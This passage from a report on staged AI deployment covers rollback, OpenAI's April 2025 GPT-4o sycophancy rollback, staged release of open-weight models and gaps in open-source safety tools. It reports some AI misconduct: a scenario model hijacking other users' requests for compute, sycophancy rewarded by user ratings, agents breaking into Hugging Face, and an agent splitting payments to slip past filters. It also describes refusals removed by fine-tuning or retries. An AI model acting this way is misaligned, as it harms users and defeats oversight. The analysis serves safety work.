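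A rollout controller can return users to the old version automatically, but this may not help if the old version has the same fault. In the scenario with the irrelevant answers, the company eventually discovers that the model itself had hijacked other users' requests to obtain more computing power. The company refuses to switch to any earlier model until it has tested whether those models might do the same.

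Shutting down a model becomes harder once people depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its scientific model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. A developer whose model runs inside hospitals or emergency services has to arrange a fallback first, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. It should also reserve the right in its contracts to restrict the model, because a promise of near-constant service could otherwise pressure it to restore a dangerous system too early.

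NIST's *Manage*, part of a guide to AI risk from the US standards agency, recommends that organisations set thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system and regularly review their backup plans. After a withdrawal, staff should preserve evidence, investigate the root cause and apply criteria for bringing the system back. Engineers who immediately overwrite a faulty release to repair the system quickly may destroy evidence they need to understand the fault. Keeping a copy of each numbered release avoids this problem.

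The company should also practise withdrawing the system during an early stage, when doing so affects few people. If returning 1% of users to the old version takes six hours because an engineer has to find a password, the company should learn this before it gives the new version to the other 99%.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rolling back to an old version changes only what the system does next. If a shop's agent has sent 200 refunds to the wrong customers, rolling it back prevents more wrong refunds but does not recover the money. The shop needs a list of every action taken under the faulty release, which it can extract from the traces if each trace contains a release number.

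Some actions are easier to reverse if the company plans ahead. An agent can move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, or wait an hour before sending a payment. If staff notice a fault within that hour, they can cancel every payment still waiting. Emails and public posts are harder to take back because people may read them within seconds.

Withdrawing a system usually does not recover information it has leaked. The bank can cancel an exposed password, but it cannot do the same for a customer's medical history. O'Brien and colleagues describe a user who obtains a pathogen design and circulates it widely. Suspending the user's account at that point does not contain the incident, though restricting access can still prevent similar ones. A faulty version may also have saved false notes in the assistant's memory, which the restored version will read unless staff remove them.

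Withdrawal can harm people who rely on the system. A small business may have let its bookkeeper go because the assistant did the accounts, and someone who confides in a chatbot every night may be distressed if its personality suddenly changes. Warning users that a stage is temporary may reduce this dependence. A bank testing an assistant can also keep its call centre fully staffed until the assistant has passed its last gate.

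### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Date (2025) | Event |
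|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| 25 April | The release is complete |
| 27 April | Late in the evening, OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts returning users to the previous version |
| 29 April | Free users are back on the previous version, and paying users are due to follow later that day |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed explanation |

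The fault came from combining changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says these included better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training makes a model more likely to produce answers that receive high scores. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

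Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. It had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

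OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the existing version. Users with the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against the favourable numbers and released the update.

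The trial could not settle the question because its evidence was too similar to the signal that had helped cause the fault. OpenAI judged the trial by ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. A model that has learned to please its raters will tend to do well on all three. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to human evaluators without improving them. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the advice was good for them.

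The rollout's timing made the mistake worse. OpenAI went from the start of the rollout to full release in about a day, and only then spent two days monitoring early use and feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. If OpenAI had paused at 5% of users for those two days, the update would have reached at most about 25 million weekly users, which would probably still have been enough for the complaints to stand out.

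Once OpenAI recognised the fault, it sensibly changed the standing instructions first, which was quick and reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first. Neither step could reverse decisions that people had already made on the model's advice.

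OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

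These are promises about process, and OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for sycophancy with them, though it later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over behavioural faults. The GPT-4o episode also gives other companies a reason to delay the next stage by a few days when a tester has a doubt they can't explain. The delay is less disruptive than a rollback, and it gives staff time to turn the doubt into something they can measure.

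### What organisations do after incidents

Most incidents leave a less detailed public record than this one. *When AI Fails, What Works?* collects 9,705 news articles about AI incidents from three databases. A language model, GPT-5-mini, found measures taken in response to the incidents in 6,893 of the articles. It then sorted the measures into 32 types, giving each article up to five labels, for a total of 23,994 labels.

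About 60% of the assigned labels matched types in the MIT taxonomy. The other 40% belonged to nine new types. Two of these, incident investigation and training or support for people, fitted into existing categories. The remaining seven formed four new categories:

- Corrective and restrictive actions include removing a feature, withdrawing a model or pausing its use in one region.
- Legal and regulatory actions include lawsuits, court orders, official investigations and fines.
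- Financial and market controls include compensation, sanctions and bans on buying a product.
- Avoidance and denial covers organisations that reject responsibility or say that no harm occurred.

The study describes the new labels as a 67% expansion of the taxonomy. This figure is the ratio of new labels to old ones, not a measure of how much more action organisations took than earlier research had supposed. The result suggests that lists of recommended safety measures leave out much of what follows a real failure, including withdrawal of the system and pressure from courts and regulators.

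Organisations often respond to an incident in several ways at once. After disturbing videos appeared in the YouTube Kids app, the company apologised, removed more than 50 channels, stopped advertising on over 3.5 million videos and began using machine learning to find the most harmful content. Air Canada suspended its chatbot after an incident that cost it only US$482 in refunds, plus legal costs. The study treats the lost trust in the airline as more important than the money. If the airline could have blocked only questions about refunds, that might have been enough.

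The counts are only a rough guide to what organisations do. They are counts of articles, so an incident that many newspapers report can be counted many times, while a quiet rollback inside a company may not be counted at all. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who similarly complains that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The other 29% of articles mentioned no response, but the organisation may have acted later or without telling a reporter.

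The labels may also contain errors. The research team reviewed 300 classified texts by hand and revised its instructions to the model until the team was satisfied with the results. Different instructions changed each category's share by only 1–3%, which shows that the model was consistent but doesn't establish how accurate its labels were.

Although the study's title is about what works, its data show only how organisations responded. An apology, a denial and a complete shutdown each count as a response, whether or not the harm stopped. To compare how well these responses worked, researchers would need to know when each one began, how many people the system was harming before and afterwards, and whether the same fault returned. Companies that stage their releases could supply much of this information from their own records.

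## Staging the release of models that anyone can download

Monitoring and rollback depend on the developer running the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run them on a private computer and change them. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them, so publication is the last step it controls.

### What the developer gives up

In the earlier formula for harm, T ends when the developer withdraws the system, but a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, and most ordinary users will probably switch, but anyone who benefits from the fault can keep the old one.

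Many safeguards also stop working once people can download a model's weights. A hosted model has safety classifiers, account checks and staff who can ban users, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without any of these. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, though the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples.

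Some models have few safeguards to remove. AISI's testers got past occasional refusals by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro by trying again. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks with harmful uses that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

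Hosting companies keep some control over how the strongest open-weight models are used, because these models are too large for most people's hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and that Mozilla describes a set-up for running it with at least 64 AI processors. Many users therefore rent access from a company that can monitor them. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that Z.ai's licence for its next model, GLM-5.3, requires hosting companies above a certain revenue to pass a security review. But criminal groups and states with their own processors can ignore the licence.

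### A possible sequence

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups, advises developers to restrict access at first to models with new and poorly tested abilities. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* suggests offering such a model through an API and watching for new harms before publishing the weights. The advice covers models that can act directly in the world, as most leading open-weight models now can. The survey by Uuk and colleagues records a similar proposal to host a model before releasing it openly.

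A cautious developer could use four stages:

| Stage | New evidence | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Faults in ordinary use and attempts at misuse | Access to the model |
| Weights for vetted researchers | How easily fine-tuning removes safeguards or adds dangerous skills | Permission to use the weights, but not a leaked copy |
| A smaller model, or separate components | What the public builds with them | Nothing already published |
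| Full weights | The effects of unrestricted use | Nothing |

Outsiders can use components such as training data, code and test results to study how the developer made a model without receiving the model itself. A smaller model gives only partial evidence about a larger one, as OpenAI found with GPT-2.

The second stage carries the greatest risk of ending the sequence early. One careless or dishonest researcher can leak the weights, though a leak can happen even during hosted access, as it did with Stable Diffusion. The developer could reduce this risk by letting researchers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, but they would then have less freedom to examine it.

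### What a hosted stage misses

Hosting a model before releasing its weights reveals much the same faults as any other limited release. It is a poor guide to misuse after publication, because the hosted model is tested together with safeguards that attackers will later remove.

Suppose hostile users send 1,000 dangerous requests during the hosted stage. A safety classifier blocks 950 of them, and the model refuses 45 of the remaining 50, so five succeed. If the model still refuses 90% of requests after publication, but runs without the classifier, 100 will succeed. If somebody fine-tunes the refusals away, the model will attempt all 1,000, and only gaps in its abilities will limit the harm. The developer therefore has to measure what the model can do with every safeguard removed.

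Further training can also add skill. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and changed only the later training. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Few outsiders could match Z.ai's training effort, but a hosted trial of GLM-5.2 could not have shown what that training would produce.

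### How developers have released open weights

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, its first downloadable language model since GPT-2, a few days before the planned release. Chief executive Sam Altman said the delay would allow more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and he gave no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Aidan Clark, who led the research, made the same point.

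OpenAI's main test was to fine-tune gpt-oss as an attacker might, making it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, while letting it browse the web, and on hacking puzzles for cybersecurity. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable than existing open-weight models. OpenAI published the weights in August, about three weeks later than planned.

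This was a better pre-release check than a hosted trial alone, because it tested something close to what an attacker would have. OpenAI also had a threshold to compare the results with. But the tests covered only two fields and the training methods of 2025, and attackers can keep applying newer methods to the same weights.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 with almost no staging. Paying subscribers could use a hosted version for a few days first. On 14 June 2026, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reported finding no model card or independent test results. Z.ai released the weights two days later. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, but it finished its assessment on 8 July, too late for Z.ai to withhold the model in response to the findings.

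When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners received access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

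Accounts of the hosted stage differ. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists ordinary subscriptions and an API among the ways to use the model at launch. Z.ai may have reserved only the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. The article also reports that Z.ai had offered a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, anonymously as Ox Alpha, and published its weights while the larger model's were still due.

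The delay gave security partners time to find flaws, but Z.ai announced roughly when the delay would end before the results were available. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the weights after release. Z.ai published the weights on schedule. The model's download page has since shown about 410,000 downloads in a month, though this probably includes repeated and automated downloads. The page has also listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

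### How much time staging a closed model buys

Staging a closed model buys time only until attackers can download an equivalent, so its value depends on how far open-weight models lag behind.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on an index of general ability. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. For cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from hacking tests. In October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

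Both headline figures count up to the day of the comparison, though an attacker could have downloaded the weights before that day. The figures therefore grow until a better open-weight model appears. AISI compared release dates instead and found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2.

| Model and field | Lag on the day of comparison | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days | 64 days |
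| Amazon's Ergo, general ability | 177 days | 175 days |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | About 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | – | 4–7 months |

Suppose a developer starts a limited preview and an equally capable open-weight model comes out 64 days later. A nine-week preview, the same length as Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview, would end just before then. A six-month preview would keep the closed model from legitimate users for about four more months while attackers used the open one.

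Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index in April, and by late October no open-weight model had matched it, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. By this measure, defenders had at least six months before attackers could download an equivalent model. That period includes the months after Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public.

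### Why the lag differs from harm to harm

An index combines many skills, but a particular attack may need only a few. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Neither result measures how far open-weight models lag in their ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

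For some harms, the lag has already ended. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Restricting a new closed model does nothing to stop this attack, but sending fixes to users faster helps.

The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, so those scores may overstate what open-weight models can do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, likewise thought that Kimi K3 was probably better at benchmarks than at practical work. AISI's figures could instead understate the abilities of open-weight models, since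 it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

A preview might delay a model's open equivalent as well as its public release, because rivals cannot easily distill, or train on the answers of, a model that only vetted partners can use. Mowshowitz believes Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Claude models. If previews do hinder distillation, lags measured from models that were public from the start would understate how long an open equivalent takes to appear after a preview begins.

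### The dispute over openness

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. Some safety research requires them, including some of AISI's. They also help organisations that build products on a model. A bank with its own copy can keep the exact version that passed its gates, add filters for its customers and return to that version even after the developer retires it. After the US government's directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, The Context advised businesses to consider a self-hosted model as a backup for the same reason.

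Defenders can benefit from weaker safeguards too. Axios reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests.

The argument for caution is that such benefits can usually wait a few weeks, while a mistaken release can't be undone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with these models, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. A joint test by the US and British institutes in July was more reassuring. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe result, running code of its choice, in any of 41 attack tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. But only weeks later,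 GLM-5.3 scored well above Kimi K3 in Z.ai's own runs of the same benchmark.

Other commentators think restrictions on closed models no longer serve a purpose. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, cites a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and takes it to mean the agencies accept that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. This may be true over several years, but maintainers with enough staff can repair many software flaws in a few months.

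A developer's caution should depend on what people can already download. A model that is weaker than existing open ones in every dangerous field adds little risk, and a long hosted stage would mostly delay its benefits. A model that would be better at hacking than any existing open-weight model deserves much more testing. Developers should also compare each model with a fixed threshold, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because ten releases that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last can add up to a large increase in risk that comparisons with existing models would miss.

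## What open-source tools still do not cover

Free tools exist for most steps of a staged release. According to *Taxonomy-Driven Analysis of Open-Source AI Risk Mitigation Tools* (2026), companies need them partly because finding and reducing harms by hand becomes difficult to scale as generative AI moves from pilot projects into production. Staging adds to this work because staff have to repeat the checks at every gate. Several other surveys have counted tools and looked for gaps, but none of those described below set out to study staged deployment, so their results are only indirect evidence of what the tools still do not cover.

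### What the surveys counted

Mozilla and Columbia University held a meeting on open-source AI safety in San Francisco in November 2024, and more than 45 experts contributed. The resulting paper, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), sorts tools by five hazards, such as harmful content and privacy violations, and by five steps: collecting data, tuning the model, filtering, evaluation and monitoring.

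The map lists eight tools for evaluating harmful content but only one for monitoring it, SynthID Text. This tool puts a hidden mark in AI-written text so that software can recognise it later, but the mark does not reveal whether the text harmed anyone. The map lists no tools for monitoring discrimination. François and colleagues concluded that few tools monitor a model's safety in production. They last updated the map in April 2025, and some newer tools now fill part of this gap, including those from ROOST, which Columbia and Mozilla launched after the meeting.

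In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) studied tools for audits, meaning independent evaluations of AI systems in use. They gathered 148 tools from sources such as audit studies, news articles and government reports, then expanded the list to 390 by searching the web and the code-sharing site GitHub. They also interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools.

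| Purpose in an audit | Tools |
|---|---|
| Choosing and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data from outside | 42 |
| Campaigning for changes | 13 |
| Giving auditors access to models and data | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

The counts add up to 412, presumably because some tools serve more than one purpose. A table in the same paper gives slightly higher counts in most rows. Many of the tools are documents. Seventy-five are statements of principle or similar texts, and only 8% of the tools for standards include code or data. The auditors often had to adapt existing software or write their own.

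In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined whom responsible AI governance tools are for and which stages of an AI project they cover. They selected 226 tools from 1,313 papers found in academic databases. Most were for designers and developers who prepare data or build models. Few were for deployers, and few covered the deployment stage.

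All three surveys found that tools cluster around building and evaluating models, but the surveys are not fully independent. Deborah Raji co-wrote both the Columbia map and the audit study, and Kuehnert and colleagues added the audit study's tools to their list of candidates. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, which reports similar gaps from 35 interviews and over 400 tools, appears to draw on the same audit research.

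Two 2026 catalogues are more up to date. LF AI & Data (2026), part of the Linux Foundation, lists more than 30 free tools that need little setup. Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) covers 83 tools for securing AI agents, 37 of which are open source or have an open-source edition.

### How a survey's categories shape its gaps

Surveys of open-source tools cannot reveal gaps that fall outside their categories. The Columbia map has no column for choosing users or moving traffic, so it cannot show whether tools for those steps exist. LF AI & Data sorts tools by nine principles, including privacy, fairness and environmental sustainability. It lists one tool, TrustyAI, as supporting eight of them, but none of the nine concerns admitting users gradually.

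Kuehnert and colleagues include a category for deployment, but they accepted only tools designed specifically for responsible AI. Argo Rollouts, Unleash and Istio would be excluded because they were built for software in general. If a bank could choose from 20 free tools to release its assistant, 18 made for ordinary software and two for AI safety, a survey with this rule would count only two and report a shortage. The Columbia map's monitoring columns similarly omit OpenTelemetry, which companies were already using to record what their software did.

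Tools useful for deployment can also end up in other categories, so a low count for deployment does not mean that deployers have nothing to use. Ojewale and colleagues file A/B testing, in which two groups of users get different versions, under performance analysis. Kuehnert and colleagues sort each tool by its subject, so a model card (a short description of a model and its limits) counts towards statistical modelling even if customers read it after release.

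Catalogues of AI tools can overstate coverage. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists questionnaires alongside software. One entry from November 2026 is a self-assessment with 30 checks on an agent's security. Users write down their own evidence, so a company could complete it without testing anything.

OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For LLM and Gen AI Apps Q2 2026* (2026) is closer to what a staged release needs, because it sorts free and commercial tools by stage of a system's life. The landscape follows the list of ten main security risks kept by OWASP, a software security non-profit, so it favours tools that defend against attackers. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users involved no attacker.

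IBM researchers have tried to connect risks directly to tools with Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools built around a knowledge graph, a database of linked entries (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk Atlas*). A bank worried that its assistant might leak personal data could look up that risk and follow the links to relevant tests, datasets and safety measures. This is useful because the advice is hard to search by hand. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* now contains more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks.

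Even with a link to a test, the bank must still choose the pass mark and decide who can refuse the release. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls IBM's framework one of the most operationally serious, but argues that its emphasis on automated detection gives too little weight to governance and human judgement, where many real failures begin. The claim rests on its authors' experience of auditing, and people who sell audits have an interest in making it. But it fits the GPT-4o case, in which OpenAI's testers had noticed something wrong and the company released the update anyway.

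### Comparing the steps of staging with the tools

The table compares each step of a staged release with the open-source tools for it. Programmers could close a technical gap, but a gap of authority remains until someone with the power to decide, pay or compel uses that power.

| Step | What open-source tools do | What is missing | Evidence for the gap | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and vetting users | Assign people to a cohort and issue keys | Knowing who users are and what they intend | Inferred from documentation | Mostly authority |
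| Scoring safety at a gate | Run test questions and simulated attacks | Good coverage of agents, languages other than English, and images | Found by surveys | Mostly technical |
| Shifting traffic | Move users by schedule or measurement | A ready-made link between safety scores and traffic | Inferred from documentation; unsettled | Technical |
| Monitoring | Record, filter and queue conversations | Reliable detection of harm in live use | Found by a survey; partly out of date | Both |
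| Rollback | Return users to an old version | Reversing what the new version did | Inferred from documentation | Partly technical |
| Keeping evidence | Store versions, test logs and traces | One record of tests, decisions and live results | Inferred from documentation | Mostly technical |

Login software is the closest open-source tool for vetting customers. Keycloak, for example, can require a second proof of identity, but a person still has to judge what an identified customer intends.

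Whether a maintained tool already joins safety evaluation to automatic traffic control is less clear. A full counterexample would score live conversations for harm, keep the scores for each release separate and change the new version's share of traffic, without the company having to write the connection itself. Several tools come close:

- Promptfoo can stop a release when a safety test fails, but it does so before any users reach the new version.
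- Argo Rollouts can change traffic in response to any score it can read from a web address, but the company has to produce the score.
- An Argo plugin has an AI agent compare the two versions' server logs, which may not show whether an answer harmed anyone.
- Bifrost, an open-source gateway, combines user limits, filters and signed logs, according to Maxim AI's *Best AI Risk Management Tools*. Maxim AI makes Bifrost, and its description does not mention moving users between versions according to a safety score.

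None of the surveys has a category for such a tool, so one could exist without appearing in any of them. A company could also fill the gap with a fairly small program that counts confirmed harms and reports them to Argo Rollouts. Producing a harm score accurate enough to control traffic is much harder. If the classifier behind the score missed harms, the program would automatically widen access to a harmful system.

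Agent Security Index lists 12 tools for auditing and observing agents, nine of which have an open-source edition. These tools mostly help staff see what an agent did, but staff still have to recognise whether it did harm.

Temporal, an open-source program for running long tasks, partly covers rollback. A programmer can pair each action with another that reverses it, such as a booking with a cancellation, and have Temporal run the reversals if the task fails. The programmer still has to write each reversal, and some actions cannot be reversed.

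The evidence about a release is scattered across tools. Naik and colleagues distinguish evaluation platforms, experiment trackers and monitoring systems, and criticise such tools for working in isolation. If a regulator asked the bank why it gave release 42 to all its customers, staff might have to find the test results in Inspect's logs, the traffic changes in Argo Rollouts, the complaints in Langfuse and the approval in an email. If the release has a different name in each tool, they may be unable to show that the version they tested was the one customers received.

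Some open-source tools partly fill this gap. The release tool Kargo tracks which versions have passed their checks in which environment, though its stages are usually copies of a system, such as test and production, rather than groups of users. Agent Beacon records what coding agents do on laptops, in automated jobs and in the cloud in a single format, according to Help Net Security's *20 open-source cybersecurity tools to keep your team ready for anything* (2026). Traccia, which Naik and colleagues built, attaches the results of safety checks to traces. A company could combine these tools, but it would have to add the pass marks and the reasons for each decision itself.

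### Filters and tests with narrow coverage

Even where a tool exists for a step, it may do the job badly. François and colleagues found that content filters mainly handled English text in chatbots. *Technical AI Governance in Practice* similarly criticizes evaluation tools, which often test a single language without the context in which people use the system.

An average can hide this weakness. Suppose 90% of a bank's harmful conversations are in English and 10% in Polish, and its filter catches 90% of the English ones but only half of the Polish ones. The overall catch rate is 86%, which might pass a gate even though a harmful conversation in Polish is five times as likely to get through as one in English.

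The open-source filters for child abuse material that François and colleagues examined compare each image's digital fingerprint with a database of known images, so they can block copies of those images but miss newly generated ones. François and colleagues also found no open benchmark for testing a model's safety in this area. Laws on possessing such material make test data hard to share, so programmers cannot close this gap alone.

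Agents are difficult to check because individually harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. François and colleagues imagine a banking agent that can view balances, save payment details and schedule payments. It schedules three payments of $9,999 at 3 a.m. instead of one transfer of $30,000, which the bank would flag. A filter that examines each payment separately would miss this. A better filter would remember the agent's earlier payments and add them up over the whole night.

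*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) argues that guardrails mostly check a model's inputs and outputs, and do not govern who authorised an action, which approvals it needed, what the agent may remember or how several agents work together. That description is too broad for some current tools, such as NeMo Guardrails, which can also check tool calls, but such a check does not establish that the right manager approved the call.

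Open-source coverage of agents has grown unevenly since the Columbia meeting. In Agent Security Index's October count, 11 of the 14 tools for MCP, a common way of connecting models to outside software, had an open-source edition, as did nine of the 14 tools for red teaming and evaluation. Only two of the 15 tools for managing agents' identity and permissions had one, and only one of the 12 tools for controlling agents while they run. That one, NVIDIA's OpenShell, was added to the directory just two days before the count. These figures go out of date quickly, and a directory of security products will miss some general software that does the same job.

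### Tools without proof, maintainers or independence

Few toolmakers show that their tools work. Only 36.3% of the tools that Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed came with evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) reviewed 37 publications that discuss such evaluations and found that most concentrated on usability, with little attention to whether a tool changed how people develop AI. A bank's engineers might find a checklist clear and quick to complete, but still release the same faulty assistant they would have released without it.

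Some tools rely on bad measurements. François and colleagues cite World Privacy Forum research that found many tools in the OECD catalogue used faulty or discredited methods to assess qualities such as fairness. At a gate, a bad measure can do more damage than a missing one, because people may stop looking for problems once a system passes. Catalogues offer limited protection, and LF AI & Data warns that it does not endorse the tools it lists. Before relying on a fairness score, a company should test the measure on a version of its system that it has deliberately made unfair.

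Open-source projects can also be abandoned. Agent Security Index lists LLM Guard, an open-source filter, as archived and unmaintained, and Helicone, which records requests to models, as being in maintenance mode. An abandoned filter may keep running for years while attackers find new ways around it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that AI coding tools are giving maintainers more contributions to review, while many projects lack reliable funding. A company that depends on a small project for its gates could pay for some of the maintenance, or at least check before each stage that someone still fixes the project's faults.

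The tools' ownership is also changing fast. Of the 83 tools in the October directory, 23 had a record of an acquisition, and 14 of those records began in 2026. Half of the tools for auditing and observing agents had such a record. Many buyers do not make frontier models. For example, the monitoring company Dynatrace bought Arize Phoenix, and the security company Check Point now sells Lakera Guard under its own name. These deals could change a tool's price or licence, but they do not give a developer ownership of the test for its own model.

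OpenAI now owns promptfoo, which creates a conflict of interest because OpenAI also develops models. Agent Security Index lists garak from NVIDIA, PyRIT from Microsoft and A.I.G from Tencent among the other main open-source tools for attacking a model in tests, and all three companies develop models. An owner could neglect attacks that expose weaknesses in its own products, or tune a model to pass the standard tests. Ownership alone is not evidence that any of them has done so, and outsiders can inspect the code or continue an earlier version independently. A deployer can reduce the risk by using tools from two different owners, such as promptfoo and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

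### Gaps that software cannot close

Programmers could start building better Polish-language filters, checks that assess an agent's actions together and a common format for evidence without anyone's permission, though they would need money and good test data. Access to a developer's system, however, requires the developer's permission. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data." The researchers found 12 tools for giving auditors access to models and data. For-profit companies had built 75% of them, and only 25% were open source.

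When a system is public, auditors can copy its outputs or ask volunteers to donate theirs, and about 74% of the tools for collecting data in these ways are open source. A journalist in the study preferred working from outside because companies control what an insider sees. But these methods do not work during a limited preview, when people outside the cohort cannot use the system. Outside auditors then depend on the developer for access, at the stage when a warning would prevent the most harm. The auditor who wished for a way to force disclosure also said that companies usually admit only people willing to praise the technology.

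Another participant's ideal was a standard inspection interface that online platforms would have to provide. It would let researchers send test requests from different kinds of account. Releasing the interface as open source would change little without a legal requirement to stop companies from switching it off after a bad result.

Open-source tools also cannot give anyone authority inside a company. Argo Rollouts can pause a deployment indefinitely until the head of customer safety approves the next stage, but it cannot stop the company from overruling or dismissing that person. A dashboard can show three harms per 100,000 conversations, but people must decide whether that rate is acceptable and whether the customers who bear the risk should have a say. Monitoring also requires authority over staffing, because a better classifier leads to more confirmed cases only if the company employs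 enough reviewers to read what it flags.
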